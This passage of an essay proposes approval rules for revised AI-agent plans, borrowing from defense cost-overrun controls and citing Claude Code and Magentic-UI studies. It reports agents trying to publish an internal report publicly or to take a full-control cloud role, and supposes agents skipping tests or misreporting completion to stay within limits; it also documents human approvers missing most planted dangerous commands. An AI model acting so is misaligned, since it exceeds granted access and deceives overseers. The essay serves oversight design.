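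The same researchers watched 12 people use the system for an hour. Three wanted changes to the plan to be more visible. Three, possibly including some of the same people, found it excessive to have to approve changes they had requested. Both complaints seem fair. People need to decide whether to accept a change the agent initiated, but if they asked for the change, they only need to see that the agent made it. One participant noticed that the agent was looking up aquarium prices somewhere other than the official website and decided to trust it anyway.

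The largest data set comes from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Users approved 97 percent of requests to take an action but rejected 39 percent of plans. Most of the actions were probably harmless, so the high approval rate is partly to be expected. To test whether people were reading the requests, a research vendor hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command.

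The testers caught 13.6 percent of these commands, while the classifier blocked 89 percent of the same ones. Testers blocked about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more requests. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this loss of attention "approval fatigue".

Anthropic published these figures to justify changing its own product's default. The testers had less to lose because they weren't working on their own projects, and people who click through requests quickly may be more likely to reach the fiftieth request. Even so, 13.6 percent is too low for permission requests to be the main protection against dangerous actions.

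The 39 percent is harder to interpret because users also reject a plan to ask for small improvements, so many of the rejected plans may have been nearly right. The figure is still some evidence that people engage with plans more than with single commands, but participants in the study by He and colleagues engaged with plans and still missed most of the flaws.

Approval rates also leave out some supervision. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reports that experienced users more often approve actions automatically but also interrupt the agent more. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic's account reposted in The Greek Courier, says some of the shift toward automatic approval may just be people changing a default they disliked.

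### More money or more authority

Agents revise plans in two ways that need different approvals. An agent may need more time or money for the same task, which resembles an over-target baseline. Or its new plan may involve taking new kinds of action, reading new data or using new permissions, which resembles a change to the contract. The Defense Department's contract guide distinguishes the two by requiring separate authorization for added work.

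The distinction matters more for agents because a dangerous revision may cost nothing. Anthropic describes an agent inside the company that failed to upload a report to an internal drive, then tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. Another agent, asked to set up read-only access to billing records, tried to use a role with full control of the cloud account. The classifier stopped both actions, which a spending limit probably would not have done.

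A larger budget should never give an AI agent new permissions. Claude Code already applies a narrow version of this rule. To approve a destructive action that its classifier has blocked, the user has to name the action and what makes it dangerous, and the approval normally covers only that action. For example, a user who tells the agent that it "can force-push" (overwrite a project's shared history) must also name the branch.

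A revised plan can also include less work than the original. An agent that is running out of money might skip half the tests and report that it finished on budget. Similarly, the KC-46A tanker reached its initial capability milestone without all the required equipment. Dropping planned work changes the content of the plan, so it also needs approval, even though the agent is requesting no additional money or access.

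### Five rules from the defense cases

Nobody appears to have tested these rules together on AI agents. Most are inferred from what went wrong in defense programs, and the evidence from agents covers only parts of them.

| Rule | Defense case | Evidence from agents |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Keep the first approved plan unaltered | SBIRS High | None |
| Show the total change from it | F/A-22 | Some users want changes more visible; no test of whether it improves decisions |
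| Set limits against both the first and the latest plan | Global Hawk | None |
| Require a cause and an independent estimate | SBIRS High | A separate classifier beat people at judging commands; no test on revised plans |
| Stop by default past a limit | Sentinel | Claude Code stops approving automatically after repeated blocks; no published test of where to set the limit |

The Pentagon's reports on SBIRS High eventually listed a later baseline as the original. An AI agent's original plan is easier to lose. Anthropic warns that Claude Code can drop a limit the user stated earlier when it condenses a long conversation, and recommends a fixed rule for anything that must stay in force. The original plan should be kept in a file that the agent can read but not edit.

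Each request to re-approve an agent's plan should show how the plan has changed from both the original and the latest approved version. The F/A-22 seemed to be on budget when measured only against its latest baseline, and an approver who sees only that comparison has no reason to ask questions.

The limits also have to apply to both the original plan and the revised one. Later comparisons left out the Global Hawk's early cost growth because they started from a newer baseline. The Nunn-McCurdy thresholds are a reasonable starting point for an agent, but there is no evidence that they are the right ones. Short tasks need a minimum overrun in absolute terms as well, since a two-minute job that takes three minutes is 50 percent over.

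The officials who reset SBIRS High in 2002 knew why the old plan had failed but not how much faulty work the program had already produced. An agent requesting approval of a revised plan should therefore explain why the old one failed and include a check of the finished work. Someone or something other than the agent requesting the money should produce the new estimate.

An agent that exceeds the higher limit should stop unless a person decides otherwise, as the law requires for a program with a critical breach. It should first leave the system in a safe state, because a half-finished change can be worse than a finished one or none. It could then still read files and prepare options, just as Sentinel could still do the work its restructuring needed.

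Below the limits, the agent can rearrange its work as it likes, just as a contractor can replan within the contract budget.

### A sample request

Suppose a company uses an agent to move 200 sales reports from an old database to a new one. A person approved the first plan on March 2 and a revised one on March 4. The company has borrowed the Nunn-McCurdy thresholds, so it requires an independent check when a new estimate is 15 percent over the latest plan or 30 percent over the first, and a stop at 25 or 50 percent. The next request might begin with these figures:

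| | First plan | Latest plan | Agent's new estimate | Independent estimate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Total cost | $2,000 | $2,400 | $2,900 | $3,100 |
| Growth over first plan | n/a | 20% | 45% | 55% |
| Growth over latest plan | n/a | n/a | 21% | 29% |
| Running time | 20 hours | 22 hours | 26 hours | 28 hours |
| Data the agent may read | Sales | Sales | Sales and payroll | Sales and payroll |

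The rest of the request would read:

> Work on the migration has stopped. The agent has converted 100 of the 200 reports for $1,500. The first plan allowed $1,000 for them and the latest plan allowed $1,200. Both plans assumed that the two databases handle dates the same way, but they don't. The agent now converts dates in a separate step, and its last 30 reports cost $14 each. A separate program compared the finished reports with the old database's output and found wrong totals in 20 of them. Repairing them will cost about $200, which the agent's estimate left out. The first decision is whether to raise the budget to $3,100 to repair those 20 reports and convert the other 100. The alternative is to repair the 20, for a total of $1,700, and leave the rest on the old database. The second decision is whether to let the agent read payroll data, which 12 of the remaining reports use and both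 earlier plans prohibited. If the answer is no, those 12 reports will stay on the old database and the $3,100 budget will fall by $168. The agent will change nothing until someone answers, and staff are still using the old database.

The agent estimated that the migration would stay under both stopping limits, but the check of finished work put it over both. GAO's check of the Global Hawk's reported cost growth had a similar effect. The independent check therefore has to begin at the lower limits, before anyone knows whether the higher ones apply.

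The approver can also pay for the repairs and refuse the payroll access. A single button to accept the new plan would combine those decisions into one. Four of the 12 people in the Magentic-UI study wanted a third choice when the system asked them to approve or reject an action.

If the approver agrees to $3,100, the project will permanently be more than 50 percent over its first plan, so the 50 percent limit will no longer be useful. US law deals with this by allowing a new "original" baseline after a critical breach. For an agent, it would be better to set a new stopping point, such as $3,500, and keep the original $2,000 in the first column of every later request.

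### Where the comparison breaks down

Resetting a defense contract can take six months, while an agent can write a new plan in seconds. Mozannar and colleagues found that Magentic-UI replanned in 52.9 percent of tasks on a set of browser puzzles. A person who had to approve every new plan on a long job would soon be clicking through the requests, as the testers in Anthropic's study did. The limits on what an agent may change without approval have to be wide enough to make requests rare, which means accepting many small changes that nobody reviews in advance.

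An agent's speed is also an advantage. Sentinel's restructuring has taken years, while pausing an agent overnight may do almost no harm. The agent can use the time to draft several alternative plans, as Drexler proposes, and the approver can reject most of them.

Cost growth is also a poor measure of harm, because an agent can leak a customer list well within its budget. It can still be a useful sign of trouble. Magentic-UI's median running time on one set of web tasks was 114 seconds when it succeeded and 237 seconds when it failed, but this is only a hint, since harder tasks would take longer anyway. Limits on cost and time can supplement checks on individual actions but can't replace them.

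The most serious objection to strict limits is that they may discourage honest revision. The manager of the AH-1Z helicopter program reportedly cut a planned purchase to avoid a critical breach, and other programs have kept unrealistic delivery dates. An agent has no career to protect, but its instructions can create similar pressure. Auto mode encourages Claude Code to keep working without stopping for questions, and in Magentic-UI the Orchestrator has instructions to try the other agents before asking the user for help. An agent that also has a firm limit might weaken a test or leave out part of the job to stay under it. No one seems to have measured how often this happens.

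A partial remedy is to settle the definition of finished work in the first plan and have something other than the agent check the work against it. Claude Code's classifier already blocks the agent from deleting tests that guard security, though not every test does. Treating an early request for more money as a normal part of the work would also help.

An agent could also avoid every limit by asking for too much at the start. A defense contractor has to negotiate its price with a customer who wants a lower one. A user who has never done a database migration has little idea whether $2,000 is reasonable for one, so the first plan needs an independent estimate as much as the revised plan does.
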